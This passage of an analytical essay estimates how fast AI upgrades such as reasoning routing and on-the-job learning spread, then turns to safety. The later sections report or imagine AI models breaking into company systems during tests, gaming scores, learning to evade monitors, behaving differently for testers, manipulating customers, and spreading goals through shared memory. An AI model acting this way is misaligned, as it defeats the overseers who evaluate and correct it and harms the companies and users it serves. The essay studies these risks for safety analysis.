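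That is a much bigger change than the one in ChatGPT, but the researchers counted every token that a reasoning model read or wrote, including the documents and code that users supplied, so heavy users count far more than light ones. A programming request often exceeds 20,000 tokens of input, about as much as 13 average requests from early 2024. Programming also grew from about 11 percent of all tokens in early 2025 to more than half by November. If reasoning models had handled every programming token and no others, their overall share would be about the same, so the rise could have come almost entirely from people who write software.

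Aubakirova and colleagues attribute the shift partly to the release of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3. Many of those developers may have switched to one of these because it was the newest model in its line, rather than for its reasoning, and got reasoning with it, much as ChatGPT's users did in August.

The researchers also infer from the quick growth of new models that switching is easy. For example, the Chinese company MiniMax went from no traffic to substantial traffic in one quarter. But according to *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026), a finance paper that also uses OpenRouter data, only 35.8 percent of applications used two or more models in the latest month it covers. Both could be true if new applications account for much of the growth of new models, while older applications keep the models they already use. An application that stays with one model gets a new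 ability only when its developer changes the model setting or the provider changes the model behind it.

### The default goes back

On December 11, 2025, four months after launching the router, OpenAI stopped automatically sending questions to a reasoning model for free users and for subscribers to Go, its cheapest plan. They could still choose a reasoning model from a menu. Plus and Pro subscribers kept automatic switching. OpenAI later moved it into a settings menu, then retired it in September 2026.

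The table shows who decided whether a question got a reasoning model.

| From | Free users | Plus subscribers |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | No reasoning model until January 2025, then the user | The user |
| August 7, 2025 | The router | The router, unless the user chose |
| December 11, 2025 | The user | The router, unless the user chose |
| March 17, 2026 | The user | The router, if the user had it switched on |
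| September 14, 2026 | The user | The user |

OpenAI said in its release notes that the December change was meant "to maximize choice". According to The Decoder, the company also told WIRED that feedback showed free and Go users preferred the standard chat, and that routing might return for free users once the technology improved. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* suggests another motive, saving money, because reasoning takes more computing than a quick reply. Gizmodo suspects OpenAI was counting on many free users never checking which model they had.

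Both explanations are plausible. In September 2025 OpenAI shortened the default thinking time for Plus subscribers after some users complained that answers took too long. In January 2026 it cut the time again because, it said, users preferred faster responses. These changes support the explanation about speed, but shorter thinking also saves money, so they don't separate the two motives.

If free users behaved after December as they had before August, their daily use of reasoning would have fallen back towards 1 percent. It may not have fallen that far, because some people had found out what reasoning could do. The line between fast models and reasoning models had also blurred, since GPT-5.1 Instant, the fast model that OpenAI released in November 2025, did a little reasoning on harder questions.

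An improvement spreads much more smoothly when users don't have to choose it. In August 2026 OpenAI made GPT-5.6 Luna the default for free users, who also got unlimited text chats and a button marked "Think". According to The Next Web's *OpenAI removes the daily limit on free ChatGPT chats*, Luna made 62 percent fewer factual errors than the previous default. Free users got that improvement in their ordinary replies, but they again had to press a button to get deeper reasoning.

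Providers will face the same decision about continual learning. If learning costs much more to run, as it would with private weights, they will have reason to leave it off for users who pay little. A company could announce that all its users can have an agent that learns, and find a year later that only a small minority have one.

### Agents in July 2026

Use of agents can rise faster. In July 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.6 and launched ChatGPT Work, an agent that works across a person's apps and files to produce finished documents and spreadsheets. OpenAI said total use of its agent products rose about 2.5 times in the week after GPT-5.6 came out, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s agents hit 10 million users as ChatGPT Work push accelerates* (2026). Codex, its coding agent, had 5 million weekly users at the end of May, 6 million on July 12 and roughly 8 million a few days later. By July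 21 Codex and Work together had passed 10 million.

AI Impacts measures a jump by how long the earlier trend would have taken to produce the same rise, and it counts ten years as substantial. The number of Codex users grew by about 3 percent a week from the end of May to July 12. At that pace, a 2.5-fold rise would take about 30 weeks, so one week brought about seven months of growth. This estimate is rough because it compares a jump in the amount of use with a trend in the number of users, and use may already have been growing faster. The jump was very large for one week but far short of ten years.

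Other changes also helped increase use when GPT-5.6 came out. Around the same time, OpenAI introduced Work for people who don't write code and combined its chat and agent tools in one desktop app, and Altman repeatedly reset usage caps to encourage use. The Decoder reports a similar burst early in 2026, when Codex grew by roughly 50 percent in one week. That also followed a new model and desktop app, and OpenAI had just let free users try Codex and doubled the limits for Plus and Pro subscribers.

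These bursts started from a small base. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Reaches 1 Billion Active Users as AI Becomes Daily Habit* puts OpenAI's active users at more than 1 billion at the end of July, so its agents reached about one user in a hundred each week. Inside OpenAI, nearly all staff used the agent products daily. They aren't typical users, because they know the tools well and do a lot of programming. Still, the gap shows that agents can become part of daily work across a company even when few of the provider's users have adopted them.

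The July figures are the closest evidence so far of what happens when agents that people already use are upgraded. They suggest that interested users respond to a better agent within days, but that the agent takes much longer to reach everyone else.

### Skilled immigrants and slow firms

In his December 2025 essay, Patel argues that AI use is low because the models can't do enough, though people blame the slow spread of technology. He quotes Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, who asks how skilled and enterprising immigrants manage to fit into an economy straight away, and answers that a truly capable AI could do whatever they do.

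The argument depends on who does the work of fitting in. When a company buys ordinary software, its staff have to learn the program and change their routines around it. A good new employee does most of the adapting, by asking questions, reading old files and working out where to be useful. Patel thinks AI workers would be even easier to take on. A company can't be sure how good a job applicant is, and a bad hire is expensive, whereas every copy of a proven model is equally good. Knowledge workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year, so he expects companies would spend trillions on AI that could do the same work, far more than they were spending in 2025.

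The opposing view is that firms adopt new tools slowly even when the tools work. Someone has to approve the budget, security staff have to check what the agent can reach, and managers have to decide who answers for its mistakes. Amodei, for example, describes executives justifying a $50 million purchase to their colleagues. Contracts, payrolls, managers and liability laws are already in place when a company hires a skilled immigrant, but few companies have a comparable system for an agent. Skilled immigrants are also not always welcomed as quickly as Byrnes suggests, since a foreign doctor may spend years getting a licence.

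ChatGPT offers some evidence on this dispute, although a reasoning model is much less capable than a skilled worker. Plus subscribers had already paid, could switch to a reasoning model in a click or two, and didn't need a committee's approval. Yet before August 2025, about 93 percent of them didn't use one on a given day. This suggests that habit and ignorance are enough to slow uptake, even without a slow firm, at least when users have to find out for themselves what a tool is good for.

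But the rise in August 2025 partly supports Byrnes. Once the system decided when to use the new ability, use of that ability rose more in three days than in the previous eleven months. A very capable agent could go much further by noticing a job that needs doing, offering to do it and showing the result. An agent that relies on its user to find the right setting has the same problem as o3 did.

Vendors have started to use defaults with large companies as well. When OpenAI brought ChatGPT Work to Enterprise customers on web and mobile, it left the feature off for a two-week preview, then turned it on unless an administrator objected. This gave administrators a deadline for a decision they might otherwise have put off for months. OpenAI was more cautious with dots, the always-on agents it introduced in September 2026, which can keep working on a goal between conversations. It left them off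 by default for Enterprise customers and did not at first offer them to Pro subscribers in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the UK.

The more an agent can do without supervision, the more often companies and regulators will probably want it off by default. This weakens Patel's argument, because the abilities that would let an agent fit itself into a company also make people want to approve it first.

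Comparing customers could show how much of the delay comes from firms. Individuals, small businesses and large companies often get the same model within weeks of each other. If agents are held back by their ability, use per person should rise quickly in all three groups once a model becomes good enough. If procedures are the obstacle, use per person should become much higher among individuals and small businesses than in large companies, even when the same model does the same kind of work.

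### A learner has less to show at first

Reasoning models are a poor guide to continual learning in one important way, because they help from the first answer. Someone who tries one on a hard problem can see within minutes whether the result is better. An agent that learns on the job starts near its old level and improves with experience, so a person who tries the feature for an afternoon has little reason to leave it on.

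Even if uptake is identical, early gains depend heavily on whether an upgrade's benefit is immediate or gradual. Suppose 24 percent of users adopt an upgrade within three days, and it eventually makes their work 40 percent more useful. If the full gain is immediate, the average across all users rises by nearly 10 percent in those three days. If the gain builds up with a τ of 60 working days, the average rises by less than half a percent.

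Learning also has to stay on to deliver its full gain quickly, whereas a router can use a reasoning model for one question and not the next without any loss to the user. An agent with the same τ that learned on only 24 percent of days would close 21 percent of its gap in 60 working days, instead of 63 percent. At 7 percent of days, it would close 7 percent.

A provider could avoid this by switching learning on for everyone, but the rollout could be uneven, as it was for ChatGPT's memory. OpenAI began testing the feature with a small share of users in February 2024. In April it reached Plus subscribers, except in Europe and Korea. A later version, which also draws on past conversations, came to free users in June 2025. Outside Europe it turned on automatically for those who already used memory, while Europeans had to opt in. An agent that learned from a company's files and correspondence would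 raise harder privacy questions than one that remembers a person's favourite food.

People sometimes grant broad access once they see a benefit. More than 70 percent of users who connected health data to ChatGPT let it use that data without asking each time, and in September 2026 OpenAI changed its default for new connections partly for that reason. But these users had already chosen to share their medical records, so they were probably more trusting than most.

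An agent that learns on the job may keep its users longer once it catches on because, as Patel argues, they would have to train a replacement. When OpenAI withdrew routing, free users lost only a convenience, since they could still get the same answers by choosing a model from a menu. An agent that had been learning for the same four months, with a τ of 60 working days, would have closed more than three quarters of its gap. Aubakirova and colleagues found that some early users of a model stay with it far longer than later users do, which they attribute to a close fit between the model and those users' needs. Continual learning might therefore spread more slowly than reasoning did in August 2025, but lose fewer of the users it gained.

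## How large the jump would be

Besides uptake and the learning curve, a rough estimate of the jump requires the share of agents that stay in one job long enough to learn from it, and how much better a fully experienced agent would be. The result should also be compared with existing growth. The capacity to run AI agents has been multiplying several-fold each year, so a 40 percent rise within a few months would be normal for this industry, though extraordinary in most others.

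### Users, sessions and instances

Claims that millions of agents are in use are usually based on counts of people. In July 2026, OpenAI announced 10 million weekly users, meaning people who had used Codex or ChatGPT Work that week. The Next Web points out that the figure is OpenAI's own estimate and doesn't show how many customers were paying or how many agents were run.

One person may start five sessions on Monday morning and none for the rest of the week. The average number of instances at work at any moment is

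weekly users × agent-hours per user per week / 168

because a week has 168 hours. If each of the 10 million users kept agents busy for one hour a week, about 60,000 instances would be running on average. At ten hours the figure would be about 600,000, and it would take nearly 17 hours per user to reach a million. A programmer who leaves several agents running overnight easily passes 17 hours, but somebody who tried ChatGPT Work once does not come close. Agents from Anthropic, Google and others would add to the total. For mid-2026, a guess between several hundred thousand and a few million instances seems reasonable, and it could be wrong by a factor of several either way.

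The number of jobs matters more for learning than the number of sessions. An accounts department that opens a new session every morning uses twenty sessions a month, but gives an agent only one job to learn. A person who asks for a slide deck and never comes back gives the agent nothing to improve at. Codex users mostly write software, often in the same codebase for months, and by July more than a million of them were also using it for other work. Early business customers used agents for month-end reporting, which recurs. So a fair share of the agents in use probably do lasting work, though these figures don't measure how much.

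### What the chips could run

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power and AI progress, gives much larger numbers, which are estimates of capacity. In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) use projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory, the scarcest component of AI chips, for 2025 through 2027 to estimate how many top-end Nvidia chips manufacturers could build. They then multiply by the number of agents each chip can serve at once, defining an agent as one continuously running session of a model like those behind Claude Code or Codex.

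They conclude that this hardware could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents on today's best models. Working around the clock, the agents would supply as many hours as 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. Since a full-time employee works about 40 of the week's 168 hours, that means roughly 33 million to 167 million agents. The same chips could run about 1.9 billion agents on DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper model. For comparison, the United States has an estimated 100 million knowledge workers.

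An earlier calculation shows how sensitive such totals are. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) models the two newest types of Nvidia chip sold by the end of 2025, which made up about 40 percent of the world's AI computing power. It assumes the chips all run Kimi K2.6, an open Chinese model with a trillion weights, and every user wants at least 35 tokens a second. Dividing its estimates of total output by 35 gives the largest number of streams the chips could serve at once.

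| Text the model reads per request | Output tokens per second | Most streams at once |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 20 billion | 570 million |
| 25,000 tokens | 6 billion | 170 million |
| 128,000 tokens | 500 million | 14 million |

The same chips can serve forty times as many short requests as long ones. Agents' requests are at the long end, since a coding session can fill hundreds of thousands of tokens. According to SemiAnalysis, a firm that benchmarks AI chips, long conversations strain the chips' fast memory, so providers have to move some of the data stored for each conversation into slower memory.

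The length of requests affects how a developer would want agents to learn. If an agent learns by rereading 128,000 tokens of notes with each request when 25,000 would otherwise do, a fixed stock of chips can run only about a twelfth as many agents. Training the lessons into the weights avoids this, but a company's private weights then need enough users to run efficiently. Longer requests reduce the number needed. In Epoch AI's model, a rack of 72 chips works most efficiently with about 870 users at a time when each request has 8,000 tokens, but with only 130 when each has 25,000. A company with 130 busy agents could therefore run its own weights efficiently on a rack, if it could pay for the rack.

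Benchmark results for Nvidia's chips are similar. Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* reports that one GB300 chip can sustain 57.5 agents at once, compared with 1.4 for the older H200. Buyers had about 1.5 million GB300s by the end of 2025, enough to run about 86 million agents at that rate.

The deployed fleet is smaller than these totals because chips also train models, make images, recommend videos and run experiments. Epoch AI notes that much of the world's AI computing power is outside the leading laboratories, partly with smaller language-model companies and with people who run open models. An update from one company also reaches only that company's agents. If a developer with a quarter of the world's agents released the first agent that learns well on the job, the worldwide jump would be a quarter of that developer's jump until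 rivals caught up.

### A jump in months of growth

AI Impacts measures a jump by the number of years of earlier progress it equals, and says it uses judgment in choosing which past trend to extend. In computer chess, it finds a jump in 2007 equal to a little over five years of progress.

AI forecasters have begun to use the same measure on much shorter trends. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, from the newsletter Forecasting AI Futures, applies it to Anthropic's Mythos Preview, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The index rose from about 153 for Opus 4.6 in February 2026 to about 161 for Mythos Preview two months later. At its earlier rate of 15.7 points a year, that gain would have taken about six months. Anthropic's own estimate of the faster growth rate implies 8.6 months, but the newsletter's scores come from a graph and, according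 to the newsletter, are probably slightly off. Subtracting the two months that passed leaves a discontinuity of between four and seven months.

The same index has risen faster since developers added reasoning in late 2024, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Reasoning, the last big new ability, seems to have sped up progress on this measure for two years. If learning on the job did the same, a measurement of the first month would miss most of its effect.

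For the fleet as a whole, the natural trend is the growth in capacity to run agents. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li) combines chip sales with an index of how fast each chip serves AI models in practice. Over the year to mid-2026, the chips' raw computing power grew 2.6 times, while their capacity to run agents grew 4.6 times. Most of the difference comes from newer chips, such as the GB300, which are much better at running agents than their arithmetic speed suggests.

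If something grows by a factor of *g* a year, the time it needs to grow by a factor of *m* is

ln *m* / ln *g*

years, where ln is the natural logarithm. With *g* at 4.6, a doubling takes 0.45 years, or about five and a half months, and a tenfold rise takes about 18 months. So if an update doubled the value of every agent overnight, the fleet would be producing what it would otherwise have produced five and a half months later, through sheer numbers.

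This comparison treats doubling the number of agents as the same as making each agent twice as good. That may be right for routine work, but a second agent doesn't help with a job that no current agent can do. The comparison also holds the model fixed, although models are improving too. If the value of the average agent were already doubling every year, total output would be growing 9.2-fold a year, and a further doubling would equal less than four months of growth.

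The next table applies the same formula to several other trends, which give different answers. Its last column uses the larger of the two estimates for the first month given below.

| Trend | Growth per year | A doubling equals | A tenfold gain equals | A 5.9-fold gain equals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens processed by all providers | 10× | 3.6 months | 12 months | 9 months |
| Revenue of leading developers | 5× | 5.2 months | 17 months | 13 months |
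| Capacity to run agents | 4.6× | 5.5 months | 18 months | 14 months |
| Capacity to serve one fixed model, long run | 3.4× | 6.8 months | 23 months | 17 months |
| Computing power of AI chips sold per quarter | 2.5× | 9 months | 30 months | 23 months |

Revenue is probably the best measure of value, because it reflects both what customers will pay and how many agents they run. It gives nearly the same answer as capacity. Li and Bye estimate that revenue has recently grown about fivefold a year. At that rate, the leading developers' revenue would reach roughly $1 trillion a year by the end of 2027.

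The trend can be far steeper inside a single developer. Emberson reports in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at list prices, has recently doubled about every month. At that pace, a tenfold gain equals a little over three months of growth. OpenAI's staff might hardly notice a jump that would shock an insurance company where use had been growing slowly.

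On the capacity trend, no conceivable update would pass AI Impacts' threshold for a substantial discontinuity, which is ten years of progress at once. Ten years of growth is a factor of about four million at 4.6 times a year, and more than nine thousand even at 2.5 times a year. The threshold works well for ships and telegraph cables, where records had risen slowly for decades, but it means very little for a trend that is three years old and doubles every few months. Employers, regulators and workers adapt in calendar time, so a sixfold rise in one month would be a shock to them even if the trend would have produced it within fourteen months.

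### Two cases for the first month

Four numbers determine how much the fleet's output rises in the month after an update. *L* is the share of the fleet's work that belongs to lasting jobs, *U* is uptake within that share, *R* is the part of the eventual gain that agents have realised by the end of the month, and *G* is the eventual gain itself, which is 1 for a doubling and 9 for a tenfold rise. Output is then multiplied by

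1 + *L* × *U* × *R* × *G*

All the inputs below are illustrative. In the low case, lasting jobs make up 20 percent of the work. Uptake is 25 percent, close to the share of Plus subscribers who used a reasoning model on a given day after OpenAI changed the default. Agents realise 28 percent of the gain, which is what the middling learning curve gives after 20 working days, and the eventual gain is a doubling. The result is

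0.20 × 0.25 × 0.28 × 1 = 0.014

or a rise of 1.4 percent. At 4.6 times a year, capacity grows by about 13.6 percent in an ordinary month, so the update would add roughly three days' worth of growth. It could not be seen in any company's revenue.

In the high case, 60 percent of the work is in lasting jobs, the provider switches learning on for nearly everyone so that uptake is 90 percent, and the eventual gain is tenfold. Agents realise all of it within the month, either because they learn in days or because they start with lessons from stored sessions. Then

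0.60 × 0.90 × 1 × 9 = 4.86

and output is 5.9 times what it was. That is about 14 months of growth in one month, or a discontinuity of 13 months. It is nearly twice the seven months' growth that OpenAI's agents saw in the week after GPT-5.6 came out, although that was a jump in use and this would be a jump in value.

The two rises differ by a factor of almost 350. The next table shows which input is responsible by changing one input at a time to its value in the other case.

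| Input swapped | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| None | +1.4%, or 3 days of growth | 5.9×, or 14 months |
| Share of work in lasting jobs | +4.2%, or 10 days | 2.6×, or 8 months |
| Uptake | +5.0%, or 12 days | 2.4×, or 7 months |
| Part of the gain realised | +5.0%, or 12 days | 2.4×, or 7 months |
| Eventual gain | +12.6%, or 28 days | 1.5×, or 3 months |

The eventual gain matters most because it has no ceiling, while the other three inputs can't exceed 100 percent. If a learning agent ends up only twice as good as one with notes, even near-universal uptake and instant learning produce a rise of about 50 percent, or three months of growth.

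The gain from learning is also the input with the least direct evidence. The Dutch call-centre staff were 64 percent better after a year than in their first month, so even a doubling would be a larger gain than theirs. A tenfold gain would require other changes too, such as managers no longer checking the work, or agents finishing whole jobs instead of parts of them. Patel's view implies a gain closer to tenfold. Greenblatt's view, that agents fail mostly for reasons other than a lack of on-the-job learning, implies one closer to twofold or less. Settling their disagreement about what holds agents back would therefore improve this estimate more than any survey of uptake.

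The low case may be an underestimate because it multiplies averages. People will be more likely to turn on learning for agents that do the same work every week. If they turned it on for every lasting job, the rise would be 5.6 percent instead of 1.4. But many lasting jobs are in software, where Amodei thinks agents already get most of what they need from reading the code, so the jobs with the highest uptake may gain the least.

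The gain in the low case also grows with time. Suppose uptake in lasting jobs reaches 80 percent after a year, by which point agents with the middling learning curve have realised nearly all their gains. The fleet's output would then be 16 percent higher than without the update, which is equal to five weeks of growth. Because that gain would be spread over a year in which capacity might have grown several-fold, an analyst would need a comparison group to detect it.

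The number of agents does not appear in the formula, so apart from pooling, the proportional rise is the same for a thousand agents as for a hundred million. The absolute amount of extra work does depend on the number. With a million instances running, learning adds the output of 14,000 more in the low case and 4.9 million more in the high case. Pooling would make the proportional rise grow with the number of agents too. If lessons from more copies follow a power law with an exponent between 0.1 and 0.3, a fleet 4.6 times as large would learn about 16 to 58 percent more. A year's delay in the arrival of learning would thus raise the eventual proportional gain somewhat and the absolute size of the jump a lot.

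### Costs, new tasks and idle chips

Neither case counts the computing that learning uses. Suppose the chips are full and a learning agent needs 50 percent more computing for each task. In the high case, the 54 percent of the fleet's computing that goes to learning agents would produce two thirds as many tasks, and output would be 4.1 times the old level instead of 5.9. That is still 11 months of growth. In the low case, output would fall 0.7 percent below the old level in the first month, because agents that had learned only a quarter of what they eventually would were using computing that others needed.

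Work that only a learner can do is harder to include. No current agent can take over a client relationship for six months, so there may be no earlier level for *G* to multiply. AI Impacts has the same difficulty with new products. When the first Xootr scooter was made, the number of Xootr scooters in the world went from zero to one, which is an infinite number of years of progress on the scale AI Impacts uses. It excludes such cases, but it argues that when a new ability matters a great deal, some broader measure that people already track should also jump, such as profit per unit of resources. For agents, the equivalent would be a developer's revenue per unit of computing. If whole new kinds of work opened up, that figure should rise sharply within a quarter or two, and if it didn't, the new work was probably small.

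Li's growth figure covers a single year, and Epoch AI expects the pace to slow. In May it estimated long-run growth at 3.4 times a year, holding the model and the length of requests fixed. Growth in the computing power of new chips has dropped from about sixfold in 2023 to about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, though Bogaart and colleagues say that any further slowing may be only temporary, between chip generations. When growth is slower, a given jump equals more months of it. At 2.5 times a year, the high case equals almost two years of growth.

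Both cases also assume that the update changes what agents can do but not how many are running. In May 2026 Epoch AI expected a shortage of computing power, because tokens processed were growing about tenfold a year and Anthropic was already cutting users' quotas at peak hours. If chips are that scarce, a better agent would mostly displace other uses of them, and part of its value would show up as higher prices.

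By October, Li and Bye were raising the opposite possibility, a glut. They calculate that if just a fifth of the new computing served paying customers at current prices, it would bring in between $2.6 trillion and $5.3 trillion a year, well above the $1 trillion that the present growth in revenue would reach by the end of 2027. If customers did not want that many agents, much of the hardware would sit idle, giving developers the spare chips that the original overhang argument needs and that they do not have now. A learning update that arrived then could raise the number of agents by a factor of 2.6 to 5.3 without any new data centres, in addition to its effect on each agent's output. Combined with the high case, that would multiply the fleet's output by between 15 and 31, equal to 21 to 27 months of growth at the 2026 pace. Few customers would find that much more work for agents within a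 month.

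## Whether a jump in usefulness is a jump in danger

Estimates of the jump, whether a few days of growth or more than a year, measure how much agents' work is worth, which can rise without agents becoming able to do more harm. For example, an agent that learns how a manufacturer codes its invoices becomes a better bookkeeper but is about as dangerous as before. Other knowledge that improves its bookkeeping, such as which payments nobody checks, also makes it easier for the agent to steal.

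### Shallow lessons

Nesov argues that continual learning might alarm the world about AI before it brings the worst dangers. He says pretraining on text gives a model general but shallow ability, while reinforcement learning gives it deep, creative ability, but only in skills for which developers have prepared practice problems. He cites the models that reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad as evidence that reinforcement learning can produce superhuman skill in a narrow field.

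If on-the-job learning adapts agents to their workplaces only at a shallow level, they will know their companies better without becoming more inventive. They could still displace many workers, which would get the attention of voters and politicians. But they would lack the deep and general ability that Nesov thinks human-level AI requires, so the risk of AI disempowering or killing humanity would not rise much. His argument fails if agents can run reinforcement learning on themselves and so add deep skills without a developer's help. He also limits it to the years before about 2029 to 2031, when he expects developers to have enough computing power to try other methods.

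Readers challenged both halves of the argument. One thought that continual learning would let an AI complete much longer projects, which would make it more dangerous. Another doubted that the public would notice, and described a professor who already believed in February 2024 that ChatGPT was learning from his students' corrections.

Nesov's argument is weaker for harms that mostly require access and inside knowledge than for harms that require a new invention, because agents may already have the skill to cause the former. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real companies' systems during security tests. The models' instructions described a simulation, but a faulty set-up had connected them to the internet. An agent with the same skill and six months' knowledge of one company's network could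 do far more damage there, even if everything it had learned was shallow.

The danger also depends on where an agent works. In *When AI Models Can Continually Learn*, the legal scholar Wilf-Townsend (2025) imagines a model that shows little ability to help make a biological weapon when auditors test it, then slowly acquires that ability while working at a pharmaceutical company or a university laboratory.

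### Reassurance that rests on weakness

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, which means pursuing aims their developers did not intend (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models had limited capabilities and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. However, they called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

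The reviewers did a relatively light review and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it redacted nothing, so the conclusion is probably what the reviewers believed.

A simple formula shows why the reason for the reassurance matters. Let *a* be the chance that a model is able to cause a catastrophe, *m* the chance that it would try, and *f* the chance that safeguards would fail to stop it. Then

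risk = *a* × *m* × *f*

Suppose *a* is 1 percent, *m* is 10 percent and *f* is 50 percent, which makes the risk 1 in 2,000. If learning on the job raised *a* to 10 percent, the risk would be 1 in 200. Now suppose that the model is certainly able to cause a catastrophe, so *a* is 100 percent, but the chance that it would try, *m*, is only 0.1 percent. With *f* still at 50 percent, the risk is again 1 in 2,000, but further gains in ability could not raise *a*. These numbers are invented, but METR's reasoning is closer to the first case.

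METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) relied partly on the limited capabilities of Claude Opus 4 for reassurance. Such reassurance weakens as models improve, even without continual learning. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low, but found it plausible that they had crossed an early-warning threshold for automated AI research.

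Nesov's prediction and METR's reasoning are compatible. If the first learning agents pick up only shallow knowledge, the limits that METR relies on would mostly remain after the update. But if learning lets agents keep a complicated project on course for months, one of those limits may disappear in all deployed agents at about the same time.

Agents might also learn to avoid detection. The first claim in the safety case that METR reviewed, according to the contents of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), is that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. An agent that learned from a monitor's scores of its work would in effect be training to get past the monitor. Cursor's coding model did something similar by issuing broken commands, although it was only exploiting a gap in the scoring.

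### Tests that go out of date

Before a release, evaluators test the same weights that customers will later use, so their results hold until the next version. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) uses an imaginary coding assistant called CodeBot to show how on-the-job learning would invalidate those results, even if nobody attacked the system. CodeBot refuses to write malware when evaluators test it. Over the next six months, security researchers discuss software flaws with it for good reasons, and it becomes better at exploiting them. Other users object to its refusals, and many of them really are security professionals, so it learns that giving in usually pleases people. It may also learn to recognise testers by their formal, systematic questions and to be more careful with them than with anyone else.

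An agent that learns by updating its weights could also forget its safety training, which is stored in the same weights as its skills. Storing lessons as written notes is safer in this respect, because a person can delete a harmful note, while nobody has a reliable way to remove a harmful pattern from weights.

An agent that is tested constantly could also learn from the tests and get better at passing them. Evaluators could avoid this by switching learning off during each test, but they would still have to test many agents. To be 95 percent sure of finding a fault that affects one agent in a thousand, they would have to test about 3,000 agents chosen at random, then repeat the tests after the agents had learned more. Those agents would hold other companies' private information, and Wilf-Townsend notes that continuous monitoring of individual copies could raise real privacy concerns.

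If all the agents pooled what they learned in one shared model, a single round of tests would cover them all, but any fault the tests missed would reach every copy.

### Forecasting how an agent will change

Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, agree that retesting an agent after every change would be ideal, but consider it infeasible when agents change often and differently for each user, so they propose forecasting instead. Before release, evaluators would place copies of the agent in a closed test environment and let them learn over many sessions from scripted tasks, simulated users and tasks the agents choose themselves. At regular intervals, the evaluators would pause the learning and measure what each copy can do and what it tends to do.

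These records would be used to train a monitor to predict an agent's later behaviour from its present state and upcoming inputs. After release, the monitor could warn people in time to step in if one company's agent was becoming more willing to help with harmful requests. The researchers also suggest "circuit-breakers" that pause or undo learning when an agent becomes hard to predict.

The monitor would have to anticipate some odd side effects. After one developer rewarded a model for a "Nerdy" conversational style, the model mentioned goblins more often. Other researchers found that models trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour also misbehaved in unrelated situations.

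Pacchiardi and colleagues identify two obstacles that could defeat the plan. Tiny differences between agents might grow until prediction becomes impossible, as in weather forecasting. Agents might also have several stable patterns of behaviour, so every copy in the sandbox might settle into a harmless one while a rare series of events in a real office leads an agent into a harmful one. Tests could reveal a harmful pattern by finding a single bad case, but they could never rule one out, and an attacker could search for the events that trigger it.

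A sandbox would also have to imitate months of events at a real company, so it would have the same limits as practice before release. Nobody knows how serious these obstacles are. The researchers want to find out by starting with today's agents, which already keep notes, and by choosing learning methods that are easier to forecast.

### How goals could change and spread

*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, a LessWrong post, describes three ways an agent's goals could change after release. The first is through the rewards it gets at work. A developer can choose training material with safety in mind, but an agent learning on the job learns from whatever gets a good result. People who bill by the hour can become less honest about how they spend their time, and an agent scored on sales might similarly learn to manipulate customers.

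An agent might also change its goals by thinking about them. An agent meant to be helpful, harmless and honest will meet cases where these goals conflict, and might settle them by ranking one above the others or by finding a simpler principle behind all three. Some people move in a similar way from ordinary morality to utilitarianism, which judges actions only by how much welfare they produce. An agent with lasting memory could keep such a conclusion and build on it.

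Shared memory would let the new goal reach other copies. The post draws on an argument by the AI safety researcher Alex Mallen that dangerous goals are especially likely to spread this way. An AI that wants long-term influence has a reason to pass that aim on to later copies, unlike one that only wants to finish today's invoices. These routes could combine if an agent picked up a bad habit at work, reasoned its way to a general goal that justified it, and wrote that goal into a memory that thousands of other agents read.

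Most of this is reasoning about systems that do not exist yet. The nearest real cases are chatbot personas that persuaded users to post text online that would bring the same persona back in other people's chats. Those personas needed people to spread them, which is much slower than spreading through a shared file. Hu and colleagues found that poor lessons did more harm when agents shared them, which supports the general worry, but those lessons were about how to use websites. Patel raises the related danger that a user could plant a hidden instruction in what the agents share.

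According to the post, all these risks are much worse if agents store their lessons in weights that people can't read and if nothing limits how far an agent can drift from the version evaluators tested. Its authors think developers are somewhat unlikely to release such agents publicly. They suggest that a developer might keep them for internal use and regularly release snapshots, which evaluators could test much as they test models now. With each snapshot, customers would receive lessons learned inside the company. Competition could disrupt this plan, especially if open models that learn without limits turned out to be much more capable.

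Learning could also make agents safer. A developer that saw an agent misbehave in an unfamiliar situation could correct it quickly, and pooling could spread the correction to every copy. If agents kept their memories in plain language, monitors could read those as well as the agents' actions and reasoning. But a method that works well for teaching agents accounting may work less well for teaching them good behaviour.

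### Three speeds

The harm from a bad change depends on how fast agents' abilities rise, how fast evaluators notice and how fast the developer can withdraw the update.

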